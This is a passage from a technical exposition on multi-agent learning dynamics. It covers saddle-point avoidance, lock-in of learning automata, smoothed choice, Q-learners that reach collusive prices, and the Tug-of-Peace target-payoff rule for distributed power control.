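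Potential games can, however, have equilibria that learning avoids. Suppose both players minimize the same cost, $\tfrac12x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + \tfrac12x_2^2$. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, but the Jacobian has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so it is a saddle point. Both players benefit from leaving it, since moving together to (1, −1) lowers each player's cost from 0 to −1. Gradient play reaches the origin only from starting points with $x_1 = x_2$. A random starting point misses that line with probability one, so the players leave the equilibrium even if they measure their slopes without error. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient play from a random starting point avoids such saddle points with probability one in general, provided the steps are small enough.

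### How often learning avoids an equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues studied linear-quadratic games, a standard test case in control theory, to find out whether avoided equilibria are common. Two players steer a shared system whose state consists of two numbers. Each player's input is a fixed linear function of the state, and its cost is quadratic in the state and its own input. In policy gradient, each player adjusts the coefficients of its function by following the slope of its cost.

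They varied two cost parameters, drew 1,000 random systems for each setting, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each system, they computed a Nash equilibrium numerically and checked the eigenvalues there. In the worst settings, the equilibrium was a saddle point in about 25 per cent of the systems. The paper gives the lowest share as 0 per cent in one sentence and at least 5 per cent in another.

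The experiment did not run the learning, so it doesn't show where players end up after leaving these equilibria. It does show that avoidance is not limited to specially constructed examples. By contrast, a single controller using policy gradient on the same kind of problem finds the optimum.

### Lock-in

A learner can also stay with a poor action because it stops trying the alternatives. Consider a rule that always reinforces the action just taken, by an amount proportional to its reward. If the player takes action $a$ and earns $y > 0$, then with step size $\epsilon$

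$$x_a \leftarrow x_a + \epsilon\, y\,(1 - x_a),$$

and the probabilities of all other actions shrink by the factor $1 - \epsilon y$. Rules of this kind are called learning automata. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, gives the formula for a player who keeps repeating one action. With a constant reward it reduces to

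$$1 - x_a(t) = \big(1 - x_a(0)\big)\,(1 - \epsilon y)^t.$$

Suppose a player has two actions, one paying 1 and the other 1.5, and starts with probability 1/2 on each. The step size is 0.5. If it takes the worse action first, that action's probability rises to 0.75, then to 0.875, and so on. The chance that it takes the worse action in every round for ever is

$$0.5 \times 0.75 \times 0.875 \times 0.9375 \times \dots \approx 0.289.$$

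Some players switch a few times before they settle, so the total chance of ending up with the worse action is higher, at about 34 per cent. It falls to about 5 per cent with a step size of 0.1, but remains positive for any constant step size.

On average, this rule follows the replicator equation, under which the worse action is an unstable rest point. But noise can move the player off that point only if the player sometimes tries the other action, and the probability of trying it shrinks so quickly that the player may never do so again. Lock-in therefore differs from the quadratic example, where the averaged movement itself pulls play back.

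Whether shrinking steps prevent lock-in depends on the scale of the rewards. With steps of $1/t$ and a reward of 1, the neglected action has a probability of order $1/t$ after $t$ rounds. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the player is certain to try the action again. With a reward of 2, the probability is of order $1/t^2$, so the sum is finite and lock-in is possible.

### What trembling changes

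A more dependable remedy is trembling, which is uniform exploration with a small constant probability $\lambda$. Let $z$ be the probability that the strategy gives to the better action in the example. When $z$ is close to zero, its average change per unit of step size is about

$$0.75\lambda + 0.5z.$$

This is positive even at $z = 0$, so the worse action is no longer a rest point. A stable rest point lies near the better action, where the strategy gives the worse action a probability of about $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the player intends the worse action about 1 per cent of the time. The same reasoning rules out any pure joint action that is not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one player has a better reply and occasionally trembles into it.

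These conclusions assume small steps. With a step size of 0.5 and very rare trembles, the player settles on one action between trembles, and a single tremble can switch it from either action to the other. The player still spends a little over a quarter of its time on the worse action. With a step size of 0.1, that share falls to about 0.2 per cent.

*Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017) shows that as trembling vanishes, play in games with positive rewards concentrates on pure joint actions. The example illustrates why this result alone does not rule out non-Nash outcomes. Chasparis proves a corresponding result with bounded measurement noise for automata that also use an aspiration level. A finite Markov chain then gives the share of time that play spends at each joint action. Its transitions describe where play settles after one player trembles.

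### Smoothed choice

Players who keep smoothing their choices end up at quantal response equilibria, which are usually close to Nash equilibria if the smoothing is weak. Suppose players in the coordination game estimate the average reward of each action and apply the logit rule to these estimates divided by a smoothing parameter $T$. If the opponent plays A with probability $p$, A earns $3p - 1$ more than B. At a rest point both players use the same probability, and

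$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3p-1)/T}}.$$

Solving this equation numerically gives the following stable points:

| $T$ | Probability of A | Average reward per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99995 or 0.0075 | 2.00 or 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.804 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.88 |

At $T = 0.2$ each strict equilibrium has a stable point nearby, and an unstable point lies between them at 0.27. When $T$ exceeds about 0.32, the stable point near (B, B) disappears. At $T = 0.5$ the players therefore avoid the inferior equilibrium entirely, but they still choose B by mistake two per cent of the time. More smoothing increases the payoff lost to mistakes, and at $T = 2$ the players earn less than they would at (B, B).

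A player can gain at most $T\log K$ by leaving such a point, where $K$ is the number of actions. This is because the logit rule maximises the average reward plus $T$ times the entropy of the strategy, and the entropy is at most $\log K$. At $T = 0.5$ the bound is 0.35, while the actual gain from always playing A is 0.04.

*Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* shows that, when smoothing is weak, only the rest points near strict equilibria are stable. In potential games, players who see only their own noisy rewards can get arbitrarily close to a strict equilibrium if $T$ is small enough. This holds even if they update at different times and their observations are out of date.

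### Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma

Much larger departures from equilibrium occur with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and changes only the estimate for the action just taken. In the simplest version the learner picks the action with the higher estimate, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two such learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither sees the other's action or remembers past rounds. For one of their parameter values the rewards are:

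| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Defect** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 0.2 more whatever the other player does. But in simulations with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learners cooperated most of the time, with brief spells of defection.

This happens because the two estimates come from different periods. For simplicity, suppose the learners ignore future rewards, which does not affect the results below. While both learners favour cooperation, the estimate for cooperating approaches 3.51 and the estimate for defecting slowly rises towards 3.71. When one learner's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, it switches to defecting, and the other soon follows. Both now defect 95 per cent of the time, so the estimate for defecting falls quickly towards 2.09. They seldom cooperate, so the estimate for cooperating hardly changes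 and still reflects the rewards of mutual cooperation. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this mechanism spontaneous coupling. To analyse it, they replaced the random updates with their averages and assumed that both learners start with the same estimates. For small $\varepsilon$, some starting points then lead to a stable point where the estimates for the two actions are equal. In the example, the learners favour cooperation about 99 per cent of the time at this point. Other starting points lead to mutual defection. Writing $g$ for half the reward from mutual cooperation, the cooperative point exists only if

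$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

The threshold is 0.67 with $g = 1.8$, but 0.18 with $g = 1.2$, where cooperation is worth less. If the starting estimates differ, the averaged system can be chaotic, though it stays around a similar point.

The coupling disappears if the learners update all their estimates at the same speed, which importance weighting achieves on average. Such learners play only undominated strategies, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

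### Randomness and timing

Other simple learners may cooperate for different reasons. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) considers learners that compare their average reward from all past high prices with their average from all past low prices. If two such learners are identical, follow a deterministic rule and receive exact rewards, they always choose the same price. They therefore compare only the reward when both prices are high with the reward when both are low, and settle on high prices. Measurement noise can break this symmetry. Douglas and colleagues note that earlier work on one such rule found the outcome sensitive to noise.

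Douglas and colleagues prove that if both learners keep exploring at random at a constant rate, they never settle on high prices. Settling here means that both favour the high price in every round after some date, so the recurring spells of cooperation described above would not count.

The outcome when exploration ends depends on chance. Suppose both learners choose prices at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the price with the better average reward. After one round, the probability that both commit to the high price is 25 per cent, and it falls exponentially as exploration gets longer. Suppose each learner earns 0.8 when both prices are high and 0.2 when both are low, and when the prices differ, the low price earns 1 and the high price earns 0. An approximation then gives a probability of about 4 per cent after 100 rounds and 0.2 per cent after 200.

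In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) tested whether spontaneous coupling depends on simultaneous updates. Their Q-learners chose among 20 prices without seeing the rival's. Profits rose well above the competitive level when both learners updated together and exploration was rare, but were close to competitive when each updated at its own random times. In a version with two prices, the learners updated together 100,000 times and then switched to updating at separate times. They stopped returning to joint cooperation and soon defected most of the time. Switching back to the high price alone earns a learner little, because its rival still charges the low price.

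### A pricing experiment with hidden rivals

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, checked directly whether the prices where Q-learners settle are equilibria. Two firms sell similar products, and each uses a Q-learning table to choose from a grid of 33 prices. (The agents also contain a small language model, but it had almost no effect on the price.) In half of the conditions, each firm sees its own past price and profit but not its rival's price. Some firms keep the same rival throughout, while others get a new one at random about every 50 rounds.

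After every 1,000 rounds of training, the researchers froze the tables, let each pair play until it settled, and then forced one firm to cut its price by four steps of the grid. With the rival's price hidden, the results were:

| | Same rival throughout | Changing rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Average resting price (Nash 1.47, monopoly 1.92) | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Profit level (Nash 0, monopoly 1) | 0.53 | 0.23 |
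| Tests in which the price cut paid at once | 80% | 60% |

The rival could not see the price cut, so it could not punish it. Most of the prices the firms settled on were therefore not Nash equilibria, even among firms with changing rivals.

These figures average over only 8,000 rounds of training, and random pricing would give a profit level of 0.38. But the difference persists with more training. In runs of a million rounds with a plain Q-learner, firms with changing rivals ended close to the Nash profit, while firms with a permanent rival ended 0.77 higher on the same scale.

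The main registered test, which combined the conditions with visible and hidden rivals, found that a permanent rival raises profits. The separate analysis of hidden rivals was added after the data were in. It is less certain why a permanent rival has this effect. One possible explanation is spontaneous coupling, but when Arslan and colleagues tested it with predictions fixed in advance, only about half came out in the right direction. Another is that a firm with changing rivals learns to respond to their average price, which is more competitive.

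Lock-in may also contribute, since exploration in the experiment fades to almost nothing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that prices above the competitive level can become permanent once Q-learners stop exploring. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) studied learners who see each other's prices and concluded that high prices persist because the learners never try the profitable deviation. The learners in both papers have more information than their own rewards, but they face the same obstacle as the automaton that never returns to its better action.

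### Are these points worth avoiding?

Mazumdar and colleagues regard non-Nash stable points as artefacts of the algorithm and consider convergence to them undesirable. This fairly describes lock-in on a worse action, where the player loses reward every round and a few experiments would reveal the mistake.

The quadratic example is less clear-cut. If player 2 moves to $x_2$ and stays there, player 1 eventually responds with $x_1 = -x_2$, and player 2's cost becomes $1.5x_2^2$, which is lowest at zero. So the origin is player 2's best choice when player 1 has time to react, even though it is the worst choice when player 1 stays fixed. The same holds for every stable non-Nash point in the two-player quadratic family that Mazumdar and colleagues use in their general proof. To do better, player 2 has to move faster than player 1 can follow, such as by jumping at random between −1 and 1. A stable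 non-Nash point of this kind can last while both players keep to their learning rules, but player 2 has a reason to switch to a different rule.

The Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma earn about 3.5 each instead of the 2 they would get at the Nash equilibrium, but when the players are firms, their customers pay for the extra earnings. Smoothing can help players who would otherwise be stuck at (B, B), but too much smoothing leaves them worse off than at either strict equilibrium.

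A designer may also choose a rule because its non-Nash rest point is desirable. For example, the two transmitters each aim for a reward of 1 and so avoid transmitting at full power.

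## Aiming for a payoff target instead of the best response

The two transmitters that each aim for a reward of 1 are in what Chandak and colleagues call a tug-of-war game, where a player who raises its action lowers every other player's reward. Players who aim for payoff targets, which engineers call quality-of-service requirements, usually settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, so the impossibility results for uncoupled rules do not apply.

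### Tug-of-war games

Player $n$ chooses an action $x_n$ between 0 and a cap $B_n$. Its reward $u_n$ is continuously differentiable, never negative, and zero when $x_n = 0$. The defining condition is that, at every joint action strictly between 0 and the caps,

$$\frac{\partial u_n}{\partial x_m} < 0 \quad \text{for every other player } m.$$

The definition does not restrict how a player's own action affects its reward. Robots that share a task fit the definition if each one receives its share of a total value that grows more slowly as total effort increases. If the value is the logarithm of 1 plus total effort, a robot working alone with effort 1 receives 0.69, and it receives 0.55 once a second robot joins with the same effort. Sensors that relay each other's data also fit if the action is the probability of being switched off. A sensor that is off more often relays fewer of its neighbours'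 packets. It also saves battery but collects less data, so its own reward may first rise and then fall as its action increases.

For transmitters, the reward can be the signal-to-interference ratio, which is the strength of the wanted signal divided by interference plus background noise. Take two transmitters with powers between 0 and 1 and rewards

$$u_i(x) = \frac{0.5\,x_i}{0.1 + 0.1\,x_j}.$$

Each transmitter has a target of 1, which it meets exactly when $x_i = 0.2 + 0.2x_j$. Both meet their targets when each transmits at a power of 0.25. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either transmitter could earn 4 by switching to full power alone. In the only Nash equilibrium, both transmit at full power and earn 2.5 each.

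The players earn more at the Nash equilibrium, but they use four times as much power, which is wasteful if a ratio of 1 is enough to decode the signal. The Nash equilibrium can also leave a player with a weak link below the target of 1. If transmitter 2's link is 0.15 instead of 0.5, it earns only 0.75 when both transmit at full power, whereas powers of about 0.38 and 0.92 give both transmitters 1.

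### The Tug-of-Peace rule

Every player starts at zero. In each round it plays its action, observes a noisy reward $y_n(t)$, and moves in proportion to the gap between its target $\lambda_n$ and that reward:

$$x_n(t+1) = x_n(t) + \eta(t)\,\big[\lambda_n - y_n(t)\big].$$

If the result lies outside the allowed range, the player uses the nearest allowed action. The step sizes $\eta(t)$ are below 1, shrink every round, and satisfy the two classical conditions.

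The table below shows how the two transmitters move with exact rewards and a constant step of 0.1. Both move identically, so each quantity has one column.

| Round | Power | Reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.669 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.790 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.209 | 0.863 | 0.137 |
| 10 | 0.244 | 0.981 | 0.019 |

In round 2, one transmitter would have earned 0.5 if the other had stayed off. Because the other also raised its power, the first earned only 0.455 and made a larger correction. A measurement error of 0.3 in that round would have changed the first transmitter's next power by 0.03.

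At (0.25, 0.25), the Jacobian of the averaged movement is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues −3.2 and −4.8, so this is a stable non-Nash point.

### Why the mutual push settles

Suppose transmitter 2 is off. Transmitter 1 needs a power of 0.2 to meet its target. Transmitter 2 then needs 0.24, transmitter 1 needs 0.248, transmitter 2 needs 0.2496, and so on. Each increase by one transmitter raises the power the other needs by one-fifth as much, so both powers converge to 0.25.

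*A Simple Distributed Autonomous Power Control Algorithm and its Convergence* (Foschini and Miljanic, 1993) uses a lemma that gives a more general test of stability. For the target rule, the lemma implies that an interior point is stable if the players could raise every reward by all raising their actions slightly, in some proportion. The transmitters meet this condition. If both raise their power by 10 per cent from 0.25, both ratios rise to 1.08, because the background noise stays the same.

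To see where play goes from zero in other tug-of-war games, consider the differential equation behind the rule,

$$\dot x_n = \lambda_n - u_n(x).$$

When another player raises its action, $u_n$ falls and player $n$ raises its own action faster, so all off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are positive. Mathematicians call such a system cooperative, even though the players here are in conflict.

Cooperative systems preserve order. If two groups play the same game and each player in the first group starts no higher than its counterpart in the second, it stays no higher. To overtake its counterpart, a player in the first group would have to draw level with it. At that moment the other players in the first group would still be no higher than their counterparts, so this player would earn at least as much as its counterpart and therefore rise no faster.

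When play starts from zero, this implies that no player's action ever falls, because a copy of play that started slightly earlier is already above zero and so stays at least as high. The actions also never pass any fixed joint action that meets or exceeds every target, because a player who drew level with it would already be earning at least its target and would stop rising. The actions therefore converge, and at the point they reach, every player earns exactly its target.

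Play that starts from zero therefore converges to the minimal target point, which has the smallest action for each player among all joint actions that give every player exactly its target. The comparison argument also proves that this point exists whenever some joint action meets all the targets. Every joint action that meets or exceeds all the targets requires each player's action to be at least as large as it is at this point.

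*Mathematical model for pest-insect control using mating disruption and trapping* (2016) applies a general theorem of this kind to insect populations. If the solutions of a cooperative system cannot leave the box between a lower and an upper point, and the box contains only one rest point, then all solutions that start in the box converge to that point. In a tug-of-war game, the box from zero to the minimal target point meets both conditions.

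Outside that box there is a weaker guarantee from Hirsch, in *Systems of Differential Equations That Are Competitive or Cooperative II*. A cooperative system has no attracting cycles, and when every player affects every other, bounded solutions converge from almost every starting point. Play that circles for ever, as in matching pennies, is therefore not a typical outcome here. (Such systems are also known as monotone, but this is unrelated to monotone games.)

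### Several target points, and a trap at the cap

In the two-transmitter game only one joint action meets both targets exactly. There can be more when a player's reward falls again at high actions. Take two sensors with actions between 0 and 1 and rewards

$$u_i(x) = x_i\,(1 - x_i)\,(2 - x_j).$$

A sensor that is always on gains nothing after paying for energy, and one that is always off collects no data. With a target of 0.288 each, the rest points of the rule are:

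| Actions | Rewards | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.288 each | Yes |
| (0.374, 0.770) and the reverse | 0.288 each | No |
| (0.679, 0.679) | 0.288 each | No |
| (1, 1) | 0 each | Yes |

The first is the minimal target point. The sensors can get stuck at the last, because if both actions rise above 0.679, the rewards fall below the target, and both sensors keep raising their actions until they reach the cap and earn nothing.

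Neither sensor can get them out alone. If one returns to zero while the other stays at 1, it can earn at most 0.25, so it climbs back to the cap. If both return to zero together, they climb to 0.2 and meet their targets.

### The theorems with and without a signal

The version of Tug-of-Peace with communication uses this joint return. When a player's action reaches its cap, that player sends a one-bit signal, and all players return their actions to zero. The step sizes keep shrinking from their current values.

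Chandak and colleagues assume that some joint action strictly below the caps gives every player at least $\lambda_n + \delta$, for some $\delta > 0$. They also assume bounded, mean-zero noise and a nondegeneracy condition. Their first theorem, for players with the signal, makes two claims about convergence:

- With probability one, the players reset only finitely many times, and play converges to a joint action that meets every target.
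- Play converges to the minimal target point with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as the first step size does.

Resets eventually stop because each one starts a new attempt with smaller steps, from a point where the average movement leads to the minimal target point. The probability that noise makes an attempt fail shrinks fast enough that its sum over all possible restart times is finite. Therefore, with probability one, only finitely many attempts fail. The last attempt may end at another stable target point, if the game has one, because noise can carry play there.

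In the version without communication, a player at its cap stays there until its observed reward exceeds its target. By the second theorem, play still converges to some point with probability one, but one or more players may be stuck at their caps and miss their targets. Play reaches the minimal target point only with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, as before.

The sensor example shows why the size of the first step matters. Suppose measurement errors are +1 or −1 with equal probability and the first step size is 0.6. With probability 1/4, both sensors measure −1 in the first round, although their true reward is zero. They then jump to 0.77, and from there the average movement leads to the trap. With a first step size of 0.1, the same errors move them only to 0.13.

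For steps of $1/(t + t_0)^\mu$, with $\mu$ above 0.5 and at most 1, Chandak and colleagues state that

$$\varepsilon = O\big(t_0^{\,1-\mu/2}\, e^{-C t_0^{\mu/2}}\big)$$

when $t_0$ is large enough. The constant $C$ depends on the game, which the players do not know. For $\mu = 1$, making $t_0$ four times as large doubles the exponent, but the players also need about four times as many rounds to cover the same distance. A small first step is not sufficient by itself, because the bound adds up contributions from all later rounds. If the steps stayed constant for long enough, noise would eventually throw play off.

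The proof that play converges with probability one is weak at one step. Hirsch's result does not cover some exceptional starting points, and noisy play could in principle track a solution that starts from one of them. Cycles are impossible with two players, but unstable cycles can exist with three or more. Showing that play avoids them normally requires noise in every direction, which Chandak and colleagues do not assume. Convergence to the minimal target point with high probability does not depend on this step.

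### A slightly random target

Before play starts, each player draws its working target at random between $\lambda_n$ and $\lambda_n + \delta$. This avoids rare targets at which the minimal point is unstable.

A single player is enough to show the problem. Let its reward be $x(x-3)^2$ for actions between 0 and 5. The reward rises to 4 at $x = 1$, falls to zero at $x = 3$ and then rises again, passing 4 at $x = 4$. With a target of exactly 4, the player moves at speed

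$$4 - x(x-3)^2 = (x-1)^2(4-x).$$

The smallest rest point is 1, but the speed is positive on both sides of it. Without noise the player would stop there, but noise would carry it past 1 and it would continue to 4. If the target is even slightly above 4, the rest point at 1 disappears. The only one left is a stable one just above 4, where the reward rises steeply.

Sard's lemma guarantees that a random draw avoids the exceptional targets, because it implies that the set of reward combinations attained where the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue has zero volume. The players lose little by drawing at random. If both transmitters drew 1.01 instead of 1, they would settle at a power of 0.253 instead of 0.25. However, the players need to choose a $\delta$ small enough for the higher targets to be feasible, without knowing how far the targets can be raised.

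The nondegeneracy condition states that, with probability one over the random targets, the Jacobian has no purely imaginary eigenvalues at points that meet the targets. Chandak and colleagues use this condition to prove that the minimal target point is stable, but it seems unnecessary for this. In a matrix with positive off-diagonal entries, the eigenvalue with the largest real part is always real. Here that eigenvalue cannot be positive, because play that starts just below the minimal target point converges to the point, and the random draw of targets ensures that the eigenvalue is not zero. All the eigenvalues therefore have negative real parts. Chandak and colleagues say that the random draw is also unnecessary in radio networks, because the strengths of the links are already random.

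### Rounds and clock time

The first theorem also states that, with the same high probability, play stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the minimal target point after a time $T = O(\log(1/\epsilon))$. The bound comes from Thoppe and Borkar (2015), *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev's Formula*, where time is the sum of the step sizes, which is the time variable of the differential equation. $T$ is therefore not a number of rounds, although the notation in the proof suggests that it is.

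The two transmitters show how much this changes. The table below gives roughly what they need to get each power within a given distance of 0.25, using steps of $1/(t+100)$. The last column is for measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance | Clock time, no noise | Rounds, no noise | Rounds, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 160 | 1,400 |
| 0.001 | 1.66 | 430 | 150,000 |
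| 0.0001 | 2.38 | 980 | 15 million |

Each tenfold improvement adds the same 0.72 units of clock time. With noise, it takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

No rule could reach this accuracy in a logarithmic number of noisy rounds. To find the right power to within $\epsilon$, a transmitter has to distinguish reward functions that differ by order $\epsilon$, and averaging out noise to that accuracy takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ observations. Thoppe and Borkar's bound is consistent with this. It gives a useful probability only if the steps are at most of order $\epsilon^2$, so covering a clock time of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ takes at least on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ rounds. Their theorem also requires rewards that are twice continuously differentiable near the target point, which is slightly more than the definition of a tug-of-war game guarantees.

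*Tug of Peace*, by Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, gives the first version of these guarantees but does not bound the convergence time. The later paper leaves open how fast any rule can converge in tug-of-war games and whether Tug-of-Peace is the fastest.

Players who seek a target payoff don't need to estimate slopes, so they can learn faster than players who seek the highest reward. Near a stable target point, their expected squared distance from it can fall as $1/t$, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ at best for players seeking the highest reward in strongly monotone games with one reward per round.

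The players may take very long to get near that point if their actions are in inconvenient units. Suppose the power of the same two transmitters is measured in milliwatts, from 0 to 1,000, so that the target point is at 250. On average, each player's power rises by at most $\eta(t)$ per round, because the shortfall never exceeds 1. The steps must add up to at least 250, which takes over $10^{100}$ rounds with steps of $1/t$ and roughly 100,000 with steps of $t^{-0.6}$. The players can avoid this by rescaling their actions, but to do so they need a rough idea of how strongly their actions affect their rewards.

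### Earlier rules for power control

Engineers had solved the radio version of this problem for exact measurements by 1993. In Foschini and Miljanic's simplest rule, each transmitter multiplies its power by the ratio of its target to its measured reward:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t)\,\frac{\lambda_i}{u_i(x(t))}.$$

This is the power it would need if nobody else changed theirs. Starting from full power, the two transmitters go to 0.4, then 0.28, then 0.256, and each round removes four-fifths of the error. Foschini and Miljanic proved that, in a model without a cap on power, the powers converge exponentially fast from any starting point whenever the targets are feasible. The rule works in any unit of power. It relies on knowing only that the reward is proportional to the player's own power when interference is fixed.

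Noise biases the rule because the average of $1/y$ is not 1 divided by the average of $y$. If the true ratio is 1 and the transmitter measures 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, it multiplies its power by 2 or by 2/3, an average of 1.33. Smaller steps reduce the fluctuations but leave the bias. With errors of this size, the two transmitters would settle near a ratio of 1.21 and use 27 per cent more power than they need. Tug-of-Peace avoids this bias because it subtracts the measured reward instead of dividing by it.

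Later rules for radio networks account for noise. In *Distributed Power Control for Time Varying Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Wong, 2005), each transmitter raises or lowers its power by a fixed factor when its measured ratio leaves a certain band. The ratios end up in a target region instead of at an exact value, and the transmitters must know bounds on the measurement error. *A Stochastic Approximation Approach to the Power-Control Problem* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2007) proves convergence with probability one for transmitters that use estimates of the inverse of the ratio. Chandak and colleagues point out that these estimates must be unbiased, which a player cannot ensure by inverting a noisy reward.

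Another approach is to estimate the power a transmitter needs. Ulukus and Yates (1998), in *Stochastic power control for cellular radio systems*, introduced a rule of this type, for which each transmitter must know the strength of its own link. Luo, Ulukus and Ephremides (2005), in *Standard and Quasi-Standard Stochastic Power Control Algorithms*, extended it to a wide class of radio systems. Each transmitter moves a small step towards a noisy, unbiased estimate of the power $I_i(x)$ that would meet its target at the current interference. The function $I$ must have three properties, which Yates had called "standard":

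- The required power is always positive.
- It does not fall when other transmitters use more power.
- If all powers grow by some factor, the required power grows by less than that factor.

The third property holds in the example because background noise does not grow with the powers. It also rules out a second solution. If there were two, we could scale up the smaller one until every player's power was at least as high as in the larger one, with equality for at least one player. But the scaled solution would give that player more power than the larger solution needs, which contradicts the equality. Luo and colleagues prove that play converges with probability one to the smallest powers that meet all the targets.

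In a general tug-of-war game, there may be no single required action to estimate. In the example, a sensor whose neighbour plays 0.2 meets its target exactly at both 0.2 and 0.8. Tug-of-Peace works in such games even when the form of the reward is unknown, but there is no longer a guarantee that only one target point exists and that play reaches it from every starting point.

### What the rule asks of the players

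Chandak and colleagues have programmable devices in mind, which run whatever protocol their designer chooses. The devices need not all adjust at the same speed. If each player multiplies its steps by its own constant, the averaged system is still cooperative and has the same target points, so it still climbs from zero to the minimal target point.

A player who ignores the rule does well and leaves the others worse off. If one transmitter goes to full power and stays there, the second's reward drops to 0.625, and it raises its power by 60 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.4, to get back to its target. The first then gets a reward of 3.57, more than the 2.5 it would get if both were at full power. The second sees only its own reward, so it cannot tell whether the first is ignoring the rule or the channel has become noisier.

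Starting at zero is harmless for new devices, but it leaves nobody with service at first or after a reset. In the two-transmitter game, the averaged system reaches the target point from any starting powers, so the transmitters could start higher. The sensors need to start low, because from actions of 0.7 each they would move toward the trap.

A new player can join with an action of zero, without a restart, if an absent player affects the others no more than one whose action is zero. The existing players' actions are then no higher than those they will need with the new player present, so play is still in the box below the new minimal target point and climbs to it. When a player leaves, the remaining players earn more than their targets and lower their actions, but they may stop at a target point above the minimal one.

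Someone must also choose feasible targets, and the players must accept them. *No Regrets* (Stiakogiannakis, Mertikopoulos and Touati) gives a test of feasibility for a radio network with no cap on power. The test uses a matrix in which each entry is a player's target times the strength of an interfering link, divided by the strength of the player's own link. The targets are feasible if every eigenvalue of this matrix is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Without a cap, the two transmitters can both meet the same target if it is below 5. The cap lowers this limit to 2.5, above which they push each other to full power.

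Finally, the theorems assume that the game stays the same while the players learn. Real radio channels change as people move, and players respond slowly once their steps have become very small. Luo and colleagues show that small constant steps keep the powers close to the optimum, though some error always remains. Stiakogiannakis and colleagues study Foschini and Miljanic's rule in continuous time when channels and targets vary arbitrarily. They use a loss that is smallest when the transmitter exactly meets its target. A transmitter's total loss exceeds that of any fixed power by at most a constant, but only if it can measure its ratio without error.

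## When the target cannot be met, and how players find a game in which it can

The theorems about Tug-of-Peace, the target rule from the previous section, assume that some joint action gives every player a little more than its target. Players who see only their own noisy rewards cannot check this in advance. If the targets are infeasible, the outcome depends on whether the players can send each other the reset signal. If there are several games, players can also move to one in which their targets are feasible.

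### Two transmitters, four pairs of targets

Chandak and colleagues prove nothing about infeasible targets, so the results in this subsection come directly from the update rule, ignoring noise. The two transmitters from before have powers $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and rewards $5x_i/(1 + x_j)$. Transmitter $i$ earns exactly its target $\lambda_i$ when $x_i = (\lambda_i/5)(1 + x_j)$. Solving the two equations gives the powers the transmitters need, and the targets are infeasible if either power exceeds 1.

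| Targets | Feasible? | Without a signal | With the reset signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Yes | Powers 0.25 and 0.25, both meet their targets | The same |
| 3 and 1 | Yes | Powers 0.82 and 0.36, both meet their targets | The same |
| 4 and 1 | No | Powers 1 and 0.4, rewards 3.57 and 1 | Endless restarts |
| 3 and 3 | No | Powers 1 and 1, rewards 2.5 each | Endless restarts |

Transmitter 1 can get a reward of 3 if transmitter 2's target is 1, but not if transmitter 2's target is also 3. For any target $\lambda_2 \le 2.5$ for transmitter 2, transmitter 1 can get at most $5/(1 + 0.4\lambda_2)$.

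With targets of 3 each and no signal, both transmitters keep raising their power until they reach the cap, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although neither was looking for its best response. With targets of 4 and 1, only transmitter 1 reaches its cap and falls short. Transmitter 2 compensates for the interference and still meets its target. This point is not a Nash equilibrium, because transmitter 2 could earn 2.5 at full power. In any tug-of-war game without a signal, players who start from zero raise their actions until each either earns exactly its target or is at its cap, and only players at their caps can fall short.

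The reset signal makes things worse when the targets are infeasible. With targets of 4 and 1, transmitter 1 reaches its cap when transmitter 2 has a power of 0.34 and a reward of 0.85. Both then return to zero, so transmitter 2 never gets the reward of 1 that it would have reached without the signal.

The restarts never stop, but they become rarer as the steps shrink. With targets of 3 each, every climb to the cap takes 0.87 units of accumulated step size. If the steps are $1/(t+100)$, the first restart comes after about 140 rounds, the second after 470 and the tenth after 620,000. Climbs also take longer when the targets are just above the limit of 2.5. The first restart comes after about 500 rounds with targets of 2.6, and after about 3,200 with targets of 2.51. During such a climb, a player cannot tell whether its target is infeasible or merely slow to reach.

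### Who gives way

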